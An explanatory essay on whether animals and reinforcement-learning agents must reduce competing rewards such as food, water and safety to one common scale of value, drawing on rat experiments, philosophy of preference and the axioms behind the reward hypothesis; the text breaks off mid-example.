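# Must an agent combine its rewards into a single measure of value?

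## The question and the concepts it needs

Suppose a deer is hungry and thirsty. It can reach a meadow or a pool before dark, but not both, and wolves often wait at the pool. Many economists, neuroscientists and reinforcement-learning researchers (who study agents that learn from reward by trial and error) hold that an agent in this position must convert food, water and safety into a single measure of value, a *common currency*, and take whichever option scores highest. Others think that animals and machines can choose, and perhaps choose well, without one.

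Aristotle wondered whether a person equally hungry and thirsty would stay stuck halfway between food and drink, and later philosophers replaced the person with a donkey, Buridan's ass. Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023), in *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, tested a similar conflict in mice. They kept the mice short of food and water and fixed their heads in front of two spouts, one for liquid food and one for water. The first lick after an odour cue determined which reward came out. The mice took one reward for a long run of trials and then switched abruptly to the other, and a mouse's last choice predicted its next one better than its hunger and thirst did. When the two needs were roughly equal, the mice repeated their last choice more than nine times in ten. An animal that compared its needs afresh on each trial would not behave like this. But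 a common scale could still produce these runs if the current activity had some extra value on it.

### Rewards, values and policies

A *reward* is a number that measures how good the immediate result of an action is. A *scalar* is a single number, and a *vector* is a list of numbers. Standard reinforcement learning gives the agent a scalar reward at every step. The assumption behind this practice is called the reward hypothesis, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists it among the field's dogmas. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes the alternative, a vector reward with one entry for each *reward channel*. A reward channel is a source of reward that the agent or its designer measures separately. If an evening at the meadow brings the deer five units of food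 and no water, its reward, written as (food, water), is (5, 0). An evening at the pool might bring (0, 4).

A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take in each situation, or how likely each action should be. The *value* of a policy is the total reward that the agent can expect from following it, with later rewards counting for less. How much less depends on the *discount factor*, a number γ between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay:

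V = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁ is the reward from the next step, r₂ is the reward from the step after it, and E is the expected (average) result. When the rewards are vectors, the value is also a vector.

If γ = 0.9 and each step is one evening, a deer that goes to the meadow twice and then to the pool gets 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.5 of food and 0.81 × 4 = 3.24 of water. If it visits the pool first and the meadow on the next two evenings, it gets 8.55 of food and 4 of water. The first plan is therefore worth (9.5, 3.24) and the second (8.55, 4), but these values alone don't determine which plan the deer should follow.

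### When one option dominates another

Some comparisons need no exchange between channels at all. One option *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every channel and better on at least one. Give the deer a second pool, farther off and shallower:

- meadow: (5, 0)
- near pool: (0, 4)
- far pool: (0, 3)

The near pool dominates the far pool because it offers the same food and more water. The deer can therefore rule out the far pool without deciding how much food is worth relative to water. Neither the meadow nor the near pool dominates the other, because the meadow is better for food and the near pool is better for water.

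Accounting for the wolves adds a third channel, safety, on which the near pool scores −1. The near pool becomes (0, 4, −1) and the far pool (0, 3, 0). The near pool therefore no longer dominates the far one, and the deer has lost the only comparison it could settle without weighing one channel against another. Dominance generally becomes rarer as the number of channels grows. If two options differ at random and independently on each of *n* channels, the chance that one dominates the other is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ, which is a half for two channels, a quarter for three, and about one in five hundred for ten. The chance is lower still where more of one good tends to mean less of another, as with the deer.

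Hayes and colleagues describe vector values as giving only a *partial* ordering of policies. The policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto front, and choosing among them requires further information about how to prioritise the channels.

### Exchange rates and scales

The usual way to supply that information is a weighted sum. Each channel gets a weight, which fixes how much one unit on that channel adds to the total. The ratio of two weights gives an *exchange rate*, which is how much of one reward makes up for losing a unit of the other. Changing the weights can change the choice even when the options stay the same. If we ignore the wolves and give food a weight of 0.4 and water 0.6, a unit of food is worth two thirds of a unit of water. The meadow then scores 2.0 and the near pool 2.4, so the deer drinks. With equal weights, the meadow wins by 2.5 to 2.0. If we return to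 the original weights and include the wolves, with a weight of 0.5 for safety, the near pool drops to 1.9 and the deer grazes.

A *scalarisation* is any rule that turns a vector into one number. The most common is the weighted sum; another scores each option by its worst channel.

*On the neural computation of utility* (Shizgal and Conover, 1996) uses the example of a shopper to explain why exchange rates are needed. One grocer sells potatoes at two dollars a kilogram and another sells the same potatoes at ten French francs. The shopper can't tell which is cheaper until she converts one price into the other's currency. She then has to choose between a rich cheese and a lean ham at the same price, but there is no published exchange rate for comparing them. Shizgal and Conover presume that her choice depends on her past experience and the state of her body. The deer faces a choice like the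 one between cheese and ham, and its exchange rate will presumably change as it drinks.

The kind of scale the numbers are on also matters. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) distinguishes several kinds, two of which matter most here. An *ordinal* scale gives only ranks. Stevens's example is the hardness scale for minerals, where a higher number means a harder mineral and any renumbering that keeps the order would work as well. On an *interval* scale, the differences are also meaningful, but the zero and the size of the unit are conventions. Celsius and Fahrenheit are interval scales, and an equation of the form x′ = ax + b converts one into the other. It makes no sense to call 20°C twice as hot as 10°C, because the same two temperatures have a different ratio in Fahrenheit.

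The values of options can work the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives three holidays utilities of 0, ¾ and 1, then rewrites them as 1, 4 and 5. This loses no information, because the middle holiday is still three quarters of the way from the worst to the best.

If the deer knew what each place held, an ordinal scale would be enough, since it would only need to know which option ranked higher. But the wolves may or may not be at the pool, and ranks alone can't determine which gamble is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with two even-odds gambles, one between outcomes numbered 2 and 4, the other between outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Renumbering the 5 as 10 keeps the outcomes in the same order but gives the second gamble the higher average, 5 against 3. An average of ranks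 therefore depends on the choice of numbers as well as on the preferences.

Weighted sums have the same problem. If a channel registers only "hungrier" and "less hungry", another equally good numbering could reverse which option has the higher weighted total. Even on an interval scale, the weight depends on the unit. Halving the unit for water doubles every water score, so the weight on water must halve to keep the deer's choices the same.

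### Three things that "must" can mean

Shizgal and Conover wrote that "for orderly choice to be possible" the brain has to represent the utility of all competing goals on one dimension. This claim depends on what "orderly" means. A common scale might be necessary for an agent to choose at all, to choose consistently, or to choose efficiently, and an argument for one of these claims may not support the others.

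The claim about choosing *at all* is the boldest and looks the weakest. A deer could follow the rule "drink if thirst is above a certain level, otherwise graze". This rule always produces an action, though it compares thirst only with a fixed threshold and never with hunger. Shizgal and Conover grant that such a categorical rule needs no common evaluation, but argue that their rats were not using one. A rat that would work for a moderate burst of rewarding brain stimulation when nothing else was on offer gave it up when it could have sugar solution instead. A rat with a simple threshold for stimulation would have taken it either way. This is evidence about how rats choose, not about whether all choice requires a scale. A separate argument, based on the muscles that competing behaviours share (the *final common path*), bears more directly on choosing at all.

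One can also make the claim true by definition. Some economists use "preference" to mean only what an agent picks. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, an agent that has to pick something then automatically has a preference between any two options. But those preferences may not be consistent with each other.

*Consistency* requires an agent's preferences to fit together without running in a circle. Suppose the deer has three feeding sites, scored for food, water and safety: a marsh at (3, 2, 1), a wood at (2, 1, 3) and a hill at (1, 3, 2). It follows the rule "of any two sites, prefer the one that is better on more channels". The marsh beats the wood on food and water, the wood beats the hill on food and safety, and the hill beats the marsh on water and safety. A deer in the wood will leave for the marsh, then for the hill, then for the wood again, using energy on each walk.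 It can always choose between two sites, but no set of numbers can describe its preferences, because the marsh would have to score higher than itself. Economists call the commercial version a *money pump*, in which a trader with circular preferences pays a small fee at some point in each round of swaps and ends up holding what she started with.

Researchers disagree about how much consistency to require. The philosopher Spurrett (2014), in *Philosophers should be interested in ‘common currency’ claims*, contrasts economists, who want preferences that nobody can exploit, with behavioural psychologists, who want a formula that fits the data. Many psychologists accept that animals value a reward roughly in inverse proportion to its delay. Such an animal may prefer a larger, later meal to a smaller, earlier one in the morning, then switch at noon when the smaller meal is immediately available.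 An economist would say this switch exposes the animal to a money pump, while a psychologist would say the animal is seeking reward in a perfectly predictable way.

An agent can also choose consistently and still do badly. A deer that always chose food over water would have consistent preferences but die of thirst. The claim about choosing *efficiently* is that a common scale lets an agent do well on the channels it needs without too much learning, memory and deliberation. For example, an agent choosing among 20 sites would need to store 190 verdicts if it kept one for every pair, but only 20 scores if it kept one per site. *The Descent of Preferences* (Spurrett, 2018) defends a related evolutionary idea, that internal states representing expected values can be powerful under certain general conditions. This is much weaker, and much more plausible, than the claim that no agent could manage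 without such states.

### The pattern of choices and the process behind them

The claim that an agent "has" a common scale is also ambiguous. Spurrett distinguishes scales that describe a pattern in an agent's choices from scales that the choosing process itself uses.

The giant sea slug *Pleurobranchaea* eats nearly any animal matter it bumps into, including the eggs of other sea slugs, but it does not eat its own eggs while laying them. A biologist can describe this restraint as part of a pattern that favours fitness, meaning the slug's success in leaving descendants. On a scale of fitness, sparing the eggs scores higher than eating them. But the slug does not use such a scale. When it lays, it releases a hormone that inhibits the movement of its mouth. Spurrett contrasts the slug with a conventional chess program, which builds a tree of possible positions, attaches a number to each, and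 uses the numbers to pick its move. The scale is part of how the program works, so changing the numbers would change how it plays.

Spurrett calls a scale that describes the pattern an "ultimate" currency and one that works in the process a "proximal" currency. Plainer names are an *as-if* common currency and a *represented* one. A scale counts as represented only if some set of states inside the agent carries information about the values of its options, and the process that selects actions uses that information. A brain area whose activity rose and fell with value but had no influence on choice would meet only the first condition.

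As-if scales are easier to establish, and more than one may fit the same animal. Fitness is one candidate and the individual's own preferences are another. The two can easily differ: people seek sex with contraceptives, and laboratory animals will work for sweeteners with no food value. Fitness also may not neatly order everything an animal does. Behavioural ecologists, who study how behaviour contributes to fitness, have had their clearest successes with narrow measures such as the rate at which a foraging animal gains energy. Spurrett notes that they have done much less well in relating fitness to how animals divide their effort between food, mates and avoiding predators, as the deer must.

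Orderly behaviour is not enough to show that an as-if scale is also a represented one, because the slug's behaviour is orderly and a hormone explains it. Shizgal and Conover infer a represented scale in their rats because it would explain the rats' orderly behaviour. They may well be right about rats, but the inference needs support from the details of the case. The philosopher Dennett (2019) said that whether we need a common currency to represent all our preferences depends on what we mean by the terms. He thought that a mind needs a functional bottleneck, a stage at which the candidates for action really compete, but that this was probably not a single place in the brain.

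## Why competing actions seem to need a common scale

A deer has one mouth and one set of legs, so it can't walk to the meadow and to the pool at the same time. The best-known argument for a common currency starts from this physical fact. Step by step, it goes like this:

1. Different behaviours use the same muscles.
2. Only one behaviour can use those muscles at a time.
3. Something must therefore select which behaviour gets them.
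4. Selecting a behaviour requires comparing it with its rivals.
5. Comparing behaviours requires a single scale on which each of them has a value.

If every step of the argument holds, an animal without a common scale can't choose. The psychiatrist George Ainslie gave a short version in 1992, which Spurrett quotes. He argued that many behaviours compete for an organism's limited set of muscles, or at least for its single channel of attention, so if the selection among them is determinate, "there must be a means of comparing them along a common dimension".

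### From reflexes to whole activities

The physiologist Charles Sherrington supplied the first half of the argument in 1906. Many nerve pathways from the sense organs converge on the same motor neurons, the nerve cells that make muscles contract. Sherrington called this shared last stretch the *final common path*. In Spurrett's summary, one reflex gains control of the path, rather than the muscles carrying out a blend or sum of all the reflexes that converge on it. The reason is partly mechanical. A muscle can't tense and relax at once, and an animal that drove opposing muscles hard around the same joint could hurt itself. Even reaching for something on a high shelf takes coordinated tensing and relaxing from the toes to the fingers, and a second movement that used a few of those muscles would disrupt the reach.

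This explains why behaviours compete. It does not explain what makes one of them win.

In 1975 David McFarland and Richard Sibly extended the idea from reflexes to whole activities, such as feeding and drinking, in a paper called *The behavioural final common path*. Shizgal and Conover cite it to support their claim about a single dimension. McFarland and Sibly assume that a biologist can sort an animal's repertoire into activities that exclude each other, and that the animal's internal state and the cues around it together determine which activity it performs. From these assumptions they derive a general way to describe the control of behaviour. Each internal state or cue is one axis of a space, and at each point in that space the animal has a tendency of a certain strength to perform each activity. A very hungry deer in front of thin grass and a slightly hungry deer in front of rich grass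 may have equally strong tendencies to feed. Joining the points where the tendency is equal gives a line like a contour on a map. The activity with the strongest tendency takes the final common path.

The two assumptions by themselves guarantee very little. If an animal's situation fixes what it does, a biologist can always give the activity it performs a strength of 1 and every other activity a strength of 0, so that the strongest activity always wins. The result is an uninformative as-if scale. The scale is more informative if the tendency to feed depends only on hunger and grass, and the tendency to drink only on thirst and water. Suppose that two different combinations of hunger and grass each exactly balance the same level of thirst. The two tendencies to feed must then be equal, so the two combinations should lead to the same choice at every other level of thirst as well. An experimenter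 could test this, and an animal that failed would not be comparing two independent strengths. Passing the test would establish a useful as-if scale for feeding and drinking, but it would not show whether anything inside the animal represented that scale.

### Shizgal and Conover's rats

The best-known experimental case for a represented scale comes from rats that worked for electrical brain stimulation. A rat with an electrode in the right place will press a lever frantically, even if it misses its only chance to eat that day. In *Competition and summation between rewarding effects of sucrose and lateral hypothalamic-stimulation*, Conover and Shizgal (1994) gave rats a forced choice between this stimulation and sugar solution, and they interpreted the results in a 1996 essay.

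The apparatus made the two rewards as alike as possible. A rat obtains and "consumes" brain stimulation in a single action, so a tube delivered the sugar solution straight into its mouth. Stimulation also never fills the rat up, so a second tube drained the swallowed solution from its stomach. The rat chose by touching one of two empty spouts and had to wait two seconds between choices. The experimenters counted how many rewards of each kind it earned in two minutes. They kept the sugar constant and varied the number of electrical pulses in each burst.

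The essay gives detailed results for one rat after 17 hours without food. The rat took the sugar almost every time when the bursts had few pulses, but preferred the bursts when they had many. It worked for bursts of 34 and 38 pulses when they were offered alone but gave them up for sugar, which rules out a simple threshold. The two rewards were about equally attractive at 43 pulses.

Shizgal and Conover then tested whether the rat could combine the two values. One spout now delivered the sugar together with a 43-pulse burst of stimulation, and the other delivered stimulation alone. The rat had given up the sugar by itself for a rival burst of 48 pulses, but it took 68 to make it give up the combination. The added stimulation had therefore made the combination more valuable than the sugar alone. Shizgal and Conover argue that two things can add up only if they share the property being measured.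 A pan balance can add neutrons to electrons because both have mass, but a voltmeter can't, because neutrons have no net charge. Shizgal and Conover infer that the sugar and the stimulation share the property of being rewarding, and that the rat evaluates both in the same terms.

Spurrett describes the rats as valuing combinations approximately as the sum of their parts, which is a little stronger than the published numbers support. If the sugar was worth 43 pulses and each pulse was worth the same, the package should have been worth 86 pulses, not 68. This doesn't rule out addition, because the value of a burst need not rise in proportion to the number of pulses. The values would add up if 68 pulses were worth twice as much as 43, but the experiment did not measure that. It found that the second reward adds value, which would also be true under other rules for combining rewards.

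Two further experiments tested where in the process the rewards are combined. In one, Shizgal and Conover gave rats a diuretic that depleted their sodium and offered them salt water in place of sugar. The depleted rats gave up stimulation for the salt, which they did not do when their sodium was normal, but their appetite for stimulation on its own hardly changed. In the other, the experimenters closed the stomach drain so the sugar solution built up inside the rat. At the start of a half-hour session, the rat preferred sugar plus stimulation to stimulation alone. By the end, it had swallowed about 30 millilitres and no longer had that preference. Two other rats came to prefer the stimulation without the sugar, so the sugar had apparently become unpleasant. Again, the value of the stimulation by itself stayed much the same.

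Shizgal and Conover explain these results with a two-stage process. A shortage of salt has to raise the value of salt without raising the value of sugar, so it must act at a stage with several dimensions, where the brain still distinguishes the two. The electrode appears to act later, after the brain has reduced each reward to a single quantity, which would explain why salt depletion and a full stomach don't change its effect. It would also explain why stimulation works even though making many neurons fire together is too crude to imitate an intricate pattern of activity. The stimulation would only need to imitate a signal whose meaning depends on the total amount of firing. Earlier work had found that stimulating many neurons slowly or a few neurons quickly could be equally rewarding.

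This explanation is good and goes well beyond the observation that rats choose in an orderly way, but it doesn't establish that competing rewards "must be represented on a single, common dimension" for choice to be orderly. *Shizgal and Conover's 'Orderly choice' argument and evidence* (2013), a post on Spurrett's blog, reconstructs the reasoning as follows: orderly choice is possible; it is possible only if the utilities of all competing resources lie on one dimension; therefore they lie on one dimension. The argument is valid, but its success depends on the "only if" premise. The post finds that the choice experiments establish order in two respects: rats give up less valuable rewards when better ones are available, and they respond to the combined value of a package. Both are facts about the pattern of choices. Shizgal and Conover say they are speculating when they move on to a neural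 system that signals utility.

The experiments also used only sugar, salt water and stimulation as rewards. They included no predators, mates or offspring, so they don't show whether a rat puts danger on the same scale as sugar. Even a complete survey of rats' rewards could not establish that an agent must combine its rewards into a single measure, because it would only show how rats are built, not whether another design would work as well.

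### A currency for the biologist

The behavioural ecologists John McNamara and Alasdair Houston also wrote in 1986 that one "has to find a 'common currency'" for comparing the costs and benefits of different actions. In the sentence that Spurrett quotes, this requirement applies to any attempt to understand behaviour through its evolutionary advantage, so the biologist needs the currency. The currency is fitness, and McNamara and Houston do not claim that the animal computes it. Their claim is therefore different from the previous one, though the two are easily confused.

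Fitness, approximated here by the chance of surviving the winter, can put food and danger on one scale. Suppose a thin deer has a 60% chance of surviving if it stays hidden tonight and an 80% chance if it gets a meal, but wolves kill one in ten deer that go out to feed. Going out gives it a 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% chance, so it should go. A fat deer might have a 90% chance without the meal and 95% with it. Going out would reduce its chance to 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5%, so it should stay hidden. A biologist needs the common scale to work this out, but the deer needs only a tendency to take more risks when it is thin, which natural selection can produce without giving the deer any estimate of its own survival.

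Clutch size in birds is a real example. Spurrett notes that in many species, the number of eggs in a clutch is close to the number that would give the parents the most surviving offspring over their lives. That number reflects trade-offs between this year's clutch and later ones, and between the number of chicks and how well the parents can feed each one. Yet there is little reason to think that an experimenter could get a bird to lay one more egg by offering it a reward. Selection has produced the trade-offs, and the individual bird probably doesn't weigh them up.

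Shizgal and Conover study what the individual rat values. They treat utility as the animal's own estimate of how much something will contribute to its fitness, but their rats show that this estimate can be very wrong. A rat that misses its daily meal for electrical pulses ranks the pulses above the food, even though the food contributes more to its fitness. Evidence for a common scale of utility is therefore not automatically evidence for a common scale of fitness.

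### Where the argument breaks down

The premise about shared muscles holds for many behaviours but not all. A deer can chew while it listens for wolves, and an eye can release a tear without interrupting much else. Spurrett compares equipment that has only one use to a car's airbag, which a sensor can trigger without involving the steering or the brakes. He also allows that an animal may have several final common paths and that a path need not lie in one place in the nervous system. If the eyes have one path and the legs another, the argument supports at most one scale for each path, and nothing so far requires the scales to match. Many conflicts remain, though, because feeding, fleeing and mating all tend to need the whole body.

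It also seems right that something must settle these conflicts, but it need not be a separate part of the brain that compares the options. Two nerve pathways that inhibit each other can settle a conflict on their own.

The move from selection to comparison is much weaker. A fixed override selects a winner without comparing anything: the egg-laying sea slug from the previous section stops feeding because a hormone stops its mouth, however good the food is. A lottery would do it too. A deer that went left or right by the equivalent of a coin toss would always go somewhere, and so would one that finished whatever it had started first. Ainslie's version excludes the coin toss, because it assumes that selection is determinate, but the slug's override is perfectly determinate. (A lottery whose odds rose and fell with the animal's needs would be a worse counterexample, since the odds themselves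 would begin to work like a scale.)

The slug's hormone overrides the smell of food without carrying any information about the value of a meal. Someone could object that the override is still a comparison, because the hormone and the smell act on the same mouth and the hormone has the stronger effect. Spurrett makes a similar argument against the view that sacred values can't be compared with ordinary ones. To move anyone to act, a sacred value seems to need some force of the same kind as the temptations it has to overcome. But two forces can be of the same kind without measuring value on a common scale. When a bolt keeps a door shut against someone pushing it, neither the bolt's resistance nor the push measures what would be gained by opening the door.

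Dennett (2018), in *Comment on Spurrett*, preferred to focus on the function and outcome of such a competition rather than argue over whether it counts as representation. He was more curious about how a brain could run one, since a programmer can simply create a counter that keeps track of utility, but a brain has no programmer. He wondered whether the brain might instead use a nearly literal economy, in which neurons compete for a physical resource that lets them grow more connections and so gain more influence. The "currency" would then be something that neurons spend, not a measure of what food or safety is worth to the animal.

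Even when an animal compares its options, it may not use the same scale every time. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, propose that people compare options only by a specific "covering value", which may depend on their current goals, motives or state, and that no universal scale underlies these values. A deer might likewise compare two meadows by their grass and two pools by their distance from cover. It could then make each choice without a common scale for meadows and pools. Or it could use the majority rule from the previous section, which always picks one of two sites, even though the resulting preferences can be circular.

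Spurrett (2009), in *Need there be a common currency for decision-making?*, examined the strong claim that options must be on a common scale even to count as competing, and that without one no orderly comparison could end in a choice. He concluded that this strong claim fails. He later wrote on his blog that he knew of no general argument for a common currency, and that humans approximately have one, some of the time, as a contingent matter of fact. The objections above support his view. The final common path gives a good reason to expect competition and selection, but the argument needs further premises to show that these require a common scale.

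### From "must" to "would help"

In *The Descent of Preferences*, Spurrett replaces that argument with a more modest one. He uses "preferences" for internal states that represent how valuable an action or outcome would be, and argues that they can help an animal select actions *efficiently*, achieving more of its goals with fewer resources. He says explicitly that his argument needs only "could", and he contrasts this with Shizgal and Conover's "must".

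The argument for a common scale starts from how many things affect whether an action is worthwhile. An action may bring food, water, rest, a mate or nest material. It may also use up energy, water, salt and time, expose the animal to predators, and keep it from gaining something else. These gains and losses vary with place and time, as do the animal's needs. The available actions also depend on the body's position, since an animal that is lying down generally can't jump. A fixed response to each cue works badly in these conditions, because a pool that is worth a long walk when the animal is thirsty may not be worth a detour after it drinks. If the animal instead has states that give each available action a value, and these values change with its needs and opportunities, it can use them to choose better actions more often, even if it doesn't always find the best one.

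A concrete quantity such as calories can often serve as the common scale within foraging. Spurrett objects to such a scale because the resource in shortest supply keeps changing. It may be calories at one time and water at another, and for a well-off person buying groceries it is more likely to be time than money. A scale in calories also could not compare a drink with a mate. The values therefore have to be more abstract than any particular reward or cost, which is roughly what economists mean by utility.

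Some roboticists have argued that an agent doesn't need to represent value. *Robots in casinos* (Kaye and Spurrett, 2016) contrasts the common-currency view with the early work of Rodney Brooks, who built robots out of simple layers of control and held that intelligent behaviour did not require representations. Brooks thought the world was its own best model, so a robot could look at it when necessary instead of storing a copy. Spurrett replies that the world doesn't contain the relevant facts. A deer may be able to see where the water is, but not how much it needs the water or whether the trip is worth the risk. He adds that a representation of value can be very sparse, perhaps no more than the level of activity in circuits that already control a movement, so it need not slow the animal down as a detailed model of the world might.

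Spurrett also takes the ability to learn from reward as a sign of having preferences. An animal that learns this way changes its behaviour when an outcome is better or worse than it expected, so some state inside it has to represent an expected value. Bees, ants, crabs and relatives of the octopus can all learn in roughly this way. The argument is persuasive for expected values in general but less so for a single scale, since an animal could in principle learn to expect amounts of food and water separately and never add them together.

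In his final version, preferences help an animal when it can put the same body parts to different uses and the available cues don't reliably indicate what matters to it. Natural selection will favour preferences when their benefits outweigh their drawbacks and when they can evolve from the animal's existing design. The condition about benefits and drawbacks is close to a truism, because it holds for nearly any trait. The conditions about bodies and cues are more informative, because they imply that an animal with few behaviours in a simple, predictable setting should benefit little from representing values, while one with many behaviours and shifting needs should benefit a lot.

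### Sterelny's fixed hierarchies

The philosopher Kim Sterelny thinks that most animals can manage with less. His *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003) begins with what he calls detection systems, which link a cue directly to a response. Spurrett's *The Natural History of Desire* (2015) explains that Sterelny treats belief-like states as elaborations of these systems. Belief-like states track something in the world through several cues and can guide many responses. The elaboration is useful because the outside world is hard to read and other organisms have reasons to deceive. For example, a cuckoo's egg may look very much like a reed warbler's.

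Sterelny thinks the inside of the body is different because its parts all benefit from keeping the animal alive, so none of them gains by sending a false signal of thirst. If internal signals are honest and clear, a more or less fixed hierarchy of drives may be enough to decide what the animal does. It flees if there is danger, drinks if it is safe and thirsty, and otherwise feeds. It doesn't need to compare a value for fleeing with a value for feeding.

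Spurrett doubts that the body's signals are so easy to interpret. Even honest signals can be ambiguous. Artificial sweeteners set off receptors whose function is to detect digestible sugar, and the response of salt receptors depends on how much sodium is already in the body. Receptors for cold outnumber those for warmth by about eight to one on the human nose and about four to one on the cheeks, while the lips have almost none for cold, so the nervous system has to combine quite different signals of being "too cold" before it can drive a person towards warmth. Genes within one individual can also conflict, and a large animal is home to many other organisms, not all of which share its interests.

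The difficulty of tracking its needs doesn't by itself show that an animal must put them on a common scale, because it could go to great lengths to estimate its thirst and temperature and still rank them in a fixed order. Spurrett's objections to the hierarchy itself are more relevant. An animal that has settled on one kind of activity still has to make choices within it. A brooding herring gull, for instance, prefers some eggs to others depending on their size, shape, position, colour and texture. The animal also has to decide when to change activities, and changing has both benefits and drawbacks. A very hungry animal will often keep feeding at a level of risk that would make a well-fed one flee. A strictly fixed order is also wasteful, because it rules out giving up a little of a higher-ranked good for a lot of a lower-ranked one.

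Sterelny could accommodate some of this by letting the strength of each drive vary, so that strong hunger outweighs slight fear. Spurrett welcomes that, but says such drives would function much like his preferences. He also thinks they disagree partly because they are discussing different things. Sterelny is looking for the origins of desires, which represent goals, whereas a preference in Spurrett's sense only has to represent the value of an action. A rat could prefer one spout to another without representing any goal that the spout serves.

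The remaining difference is how far the trade-offs extend, and Spurrett concedes a good deal on this point. An animal might flee whenever danger passes a threshold and keep fleeing until it detects safety, without weighing the danger against the food it leaves behind. Hunger could raise the threshold, which would make the animal sensitive to costs and benefits without placing all its options on one scale. Some actions, such as a newborn's first movements to get food, may be so important that evolution has made them unconditional. Limited time and capacity may allow only a patchwork of partial comparisons. In Spurrett's example, an omnivore with an otherwise simple life might rank its foods in fine detail but use a much cruder system to decide when to stop eating and do something else.

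## When consistent preferences reduce to one number

An animal has a reason to select one action at a time because its behaviours share muscles, but this does not require its selections to be consistent with one another. Consistency conditions support a much stronger argument for a common scale, because if an agent's preferences satisfy certain combinations of these conditions, they must fit such a scale.

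Reinforcement-learning researchers call the strongest conclusion of this kind the *reward hypothesis*. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, stated in 2004 that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a scalar reward the agent receives. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) applies a related idea to animals and treats a squirrel's behaviour as maximising one cumulative reward, such as satiation.

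Sutton's wording of the hypothesis is informal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) specifies exactly what must be true of a goal for the hypothesis to hold. It gives five axioms, which are conditions on an agent's preferences. Four of them come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who developed the modern theory of expected utility in the 1940s.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

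The axioms concern preferences among gambles, and a sure outcome counts as a gamble with one possible result. This example leaves out the wolves and uses three of the deer's sites, scored for food and water: the meadow at (5, 0), the near pool at (0, 4) and the far pool at (0, 3). Suppose the deer prefers the meadow to the near pool and the near pool to the far pool.

*Completeness* requires that, for every pair of gambles, the deer either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Ranking gambles by dominance alone doesn't meet this condition, since neither the meadow nor the near pool dominates the other.

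*Transitivity* requires that if the deer likes the meadow at least as much as the near pool, and the near pool at least as much as the far pool, then it likes the meadow at least as much as the far pool. The majority rule broke this axiom when it produced a circle of preferences among marsh, wood and hill.

*Independence* is less obvious. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the deer gets its choice of site or has to go to the far pool. If it prefers the meadow to the near pool outright, it must also prefer "meadow on heads, far pool on tails" to "near pool on heads, far pool on tails". The reasoning is that tails brings the same result either way, and the deer never gets both the heads and tails results, so one can't make up for what the other lacks.

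*Continuity* requires a break-even point. Offer the deer a choice between the near pool for certain and a gamble that leads to the meadow with probability *p* and otherwise to the far pool. When *p* is close to 1 the gamble looks better, and when *p* is close to 0 the near pool does. Somewhere in between, the deer must be indifferent. (A deer with a lexical ordering, for which any gain in food outweighs every gain in water, has no such point, because it takes the gamble however small *p* is.)

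The break-even point turns preferences into numbers. If the far pool scores 0 and the meadow scores 1, and the deer is indifferent when *p* is 0.7, then the near pool scores 0.7. These scores also determine choices the deer hasn't yet faced. An even chance of either pool is worth 0.35, while a 30% chance of the meadow with a 70% chance of the far pool is worth 0.30, so the deer must prefer the first gamble.

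Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function *u* such that the agent prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected *u*. Only the zero and the unit of *u* are arbitrary, which makes it an interval scale like Celsius.

The theorem scores whole outcomes, so 0.7 is the utility of having four units of water and no food, not of water itself. The utility function might be a weighted sum of food and water, but it might also be their product or the smaller of the two amounts. The axioms therefore give each outcome a single number without implying a constant exchange rate between food and water. Getting a weighted sum takes a further condition, such as the one in John Harsanyi's theorem.

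Second, the scale is only an as-if common currency, since an observer calculated the 0.7 from existing preferences. A deer whose habits happened to satisfy the axioms would have a utility function even if nothing in its brain corresponded to it.

### From a score for a history to a reward for a step

The reward hypothesis concerns the rewards an agent receives at each step, not a single score for its whole life. Bowling and colleagues therefore start from preferences over *histories*, finite sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles among histories. The agent prefers one policy to another if, for all histories from some length onwards, it prefers those that the first policy tends to produce.

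If these preferences satisfy the four axioms, every history *h* has a utility *u*(*h*). One could then define the reward for a step as the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far. But that reward could depend on the entire history, so an agent or a designer would need a complete memory to compute it. In most reinforcement learning, the reward is *Markov*, meaning it depends only on the latest step.

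To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. It requires that placing the same step *t*, such as an evening at the meadow, in front of two futures shrinks the difference between them by a factor γ(*t*). This factor lies between 0 and 1 and is the same for any two futures.

Bowling and colleagues express this using preferences alone, without assigning numbers first. Suppose the deer is indifferent between an even gamble on A or D and an even gamble on B or C. Then it prefers A to B by as much as it prefers C to D. When γ(*t*) is 1, the axiom concerns two gambles on a fair coin. One gives *t*·A on heads and B on tails, and the other gives *t*·B on heads and A on tails. The deer must be indifferent between them, so it doesn't mind which of the two futures the extra evening delays. For smaller values of γ(*t*), the coin is biased by an amount that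 depends on γ(*t*).

In terms of utilities, the axiom comes to this:

u(t·A) + γ(t)u(B) = u(t·B) + γ(t)u(A)

Now let B be the empty history, in which nothing happens, and set its utility to 0. Then *t*·B is just the step *t* by itself. If we call its utility *r*(*t*) and write *h* for the future A, we get

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

So the utility of a history is the reward for its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest. Applying this equation repeatedly gives the sum of discounted rewards that defines a policy's value, except that the discount may vary from step to step.

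The deer's two three-evening plans show the equation at work. With the earlier weights of 0.4 on food and 0.6 on water, an evening at the meadow earns 2.0 and one at the near pool 2.4. Take γ = 0.9 throughout. For the plan of meadow, meadow, pool, we work backwards:

- the last evening is worth 2.4
- the last two are worth 2.0 + 0.9 × 2.4 = 4.16
- all three are worth 2.0 + 0.9 × 4.16 = 5.744

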